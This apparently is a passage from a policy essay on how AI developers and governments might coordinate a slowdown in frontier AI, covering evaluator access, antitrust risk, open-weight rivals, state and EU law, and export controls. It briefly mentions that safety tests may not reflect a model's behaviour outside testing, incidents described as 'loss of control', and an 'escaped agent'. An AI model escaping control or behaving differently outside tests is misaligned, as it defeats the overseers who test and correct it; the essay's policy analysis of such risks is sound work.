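The example of the evaluators is modest evidence for the "race to the top." OpenAI promised to copy an intrusive safeguard as soon as Anthropic adopted it, and two months later delivered a weaker version. Nothing similar has happened with Anthropic's training delay. A few hours after Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become instead, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

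### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A company is more likely to keep an agreement if others would notice a breach. If reliable checks raised each of six developers' chance of complying from 90% to 98%, the chance that all of them complied would rise from 53% to 89%.

Outsiders can easily check some promises, such as when a company will release a model to the public or how often the model will refuse dangerous requests. Promises about training are harder to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its delayed training run, as Tech Trenches points out, and outsiders can't see when the run begins. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which makes models more capable, and much of the same research could do both.

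Evaluators inside the company could help with all of this, which is why Amodei treats them as the basis for any joint slowdown. He compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. To explain a risk, evaluators may need to publish the details that would be most useful to competitors. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

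Even with full access, evaluators would face a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test. Developers who agree to stop when a model becomes dangerous may therefore dispute when that has happened. A rule based on dates or computing power would be cruder but easier to check.

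Mowshowitz worries that companies such as xAI or Meta could meet a legal duty to publish a risk report without seriously assessing the risk. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to stop developing or selling products could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically. These normally include agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as such an agreement.

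The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work and notifies the others. They then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after dealing with the danger. The legal risk would be low if each company decided on its own under public pressure, because there would be no agreement, but high if they all signed a contract.

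Each company could also sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement exists.

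Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more generously, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the companies' deals. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by states that don't have to follow federal policy.

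The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines could explain when a safety agreement would get the more flexible treatment. A law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would solve more of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

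Competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why companies have taken so few of the steps it allows. It doesn't stop a company from admitting evaluators, publishing test results or delaying a release on its own. Common testing standards would probably also be much easier to defend legally than a joint pause.

### Developers outside the agreements

All six signatories of the White House accord are American companies. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published some of the most capable open-weight models, are outside it, as is France's Mistral. If an outsider is six months behind, the signatories have some time to slow down. But even if they all keep their promises, the outsider can publish a model as capable as their current ones once it catches up.

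Publishing a model's weights also makes a breach permanent, because the company can't withdraw the model when the other developers object. An agreement that covers open models therefore has to work before release, when outsiders know least about the model.

The companies have not agreed on how to respond. In July 2026, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in support of open-weight models. Three days later it published its position, in which Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, according to Willison. He called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI said it wanted to develop pacing tools with the open-source community.

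Outsiders also have reasons to distrust such agreements. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams let the leading companies decide who may compete with them. A Chinese company has even less reason to accept limits designed in Washington by rivals who also want to restrict its access to chips. An agreement that only preserved the current order would give such a company little in return for slowing down.

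### What governments can reach

A government can act quickly against a closed model made by a company in its jurisdiction. In June 2026 the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. The US government could not suspend access to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 in the same way.

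The order therefore removed a heavily guarded model for a time and left a less guarded one available. That doesn't make the order a mistake, because Fable 5 was the more capable model, and a government may reasonably stop a dangerous model even if a weaker one is freely available. But some of Fable's legitimate customers may have turned to GLM-5.2, and the order didn't affect attackers who wanted to use it.

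Most American measures have been voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August the White House called in leading companies to end confusion about how the government would review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were not public.

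State laws create firmer duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and Anthropic has backed a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315. According to Lawfare, the California and New York requirements depend on a developer having annual revenue of at least $500 million. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would fall well below that threshold. The exemption spares small companies expensive paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is when the company gives it away.

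California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." The lawsuit could make other companies with something to lose in California more careful, but it would have less effect on a developer with no offices, assets or large customers there.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its exemptions for open models don't cover those that pose a systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Z.ai's size in 2025, €15 million would be more than a tenth of a year's revenue. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. This could stop European businesses from offering a dangerous open model as a service, but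 it wouldn't delete copies on private computers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now wants Congress to do more. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would require risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release. A government agency or licensed third party would test the models with access similar to an employee's, and officials could block training or deployment if safeguards had not kept up with capabilities.

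He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. That is shorter than the lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, so it seems they could wait once and stay ahead. But the rule would apply to each new advance, and three advances would mean six to nine months of waiting. The actual delay to their research would be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

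A law would bind companies that refuse to sign agreements and remove most of the difficulty with competition law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Le Pogam objects that the plan depends entirely on officials who might misuse their power to shut down a company's AI. Clear legal limits and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but an official who can act fast enough to stop a dangerous training run will always have considerable power.

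An American law would still not bind a company in Beijing, so Amodei combines it with tighter export controls. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and do more to prevent distillation and theft of weights. Each month these measures added to the followers' lag would let American companies delay for another month without falling behind. The measures would not affect models that are already public, and they would give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to develop their own chips. President Trump has instead used the Chinese threat to argue for lighter rules at home.

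Export controls also make cooperation more awkward, since the United States would be asking China for restraint while trying to hold it back. Still, after a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. A warning through that channel about an escaped agent or a stolen model could prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit what either country's companies may train or publish.

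The Chinese government has much more direct power over Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek than the US government does. It could require safety tests before they publish weights, as it already requires them to follow rules on political content. It would have its own reasons to do this, since Chinese hospitals and banks run software with the same flaws as everyone else's, and Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use Mythos to find them. But open models have won Chinese developers customers around the world, and the government may be reluctant to give up that advantage while American companies keep the strongest models for themselves.
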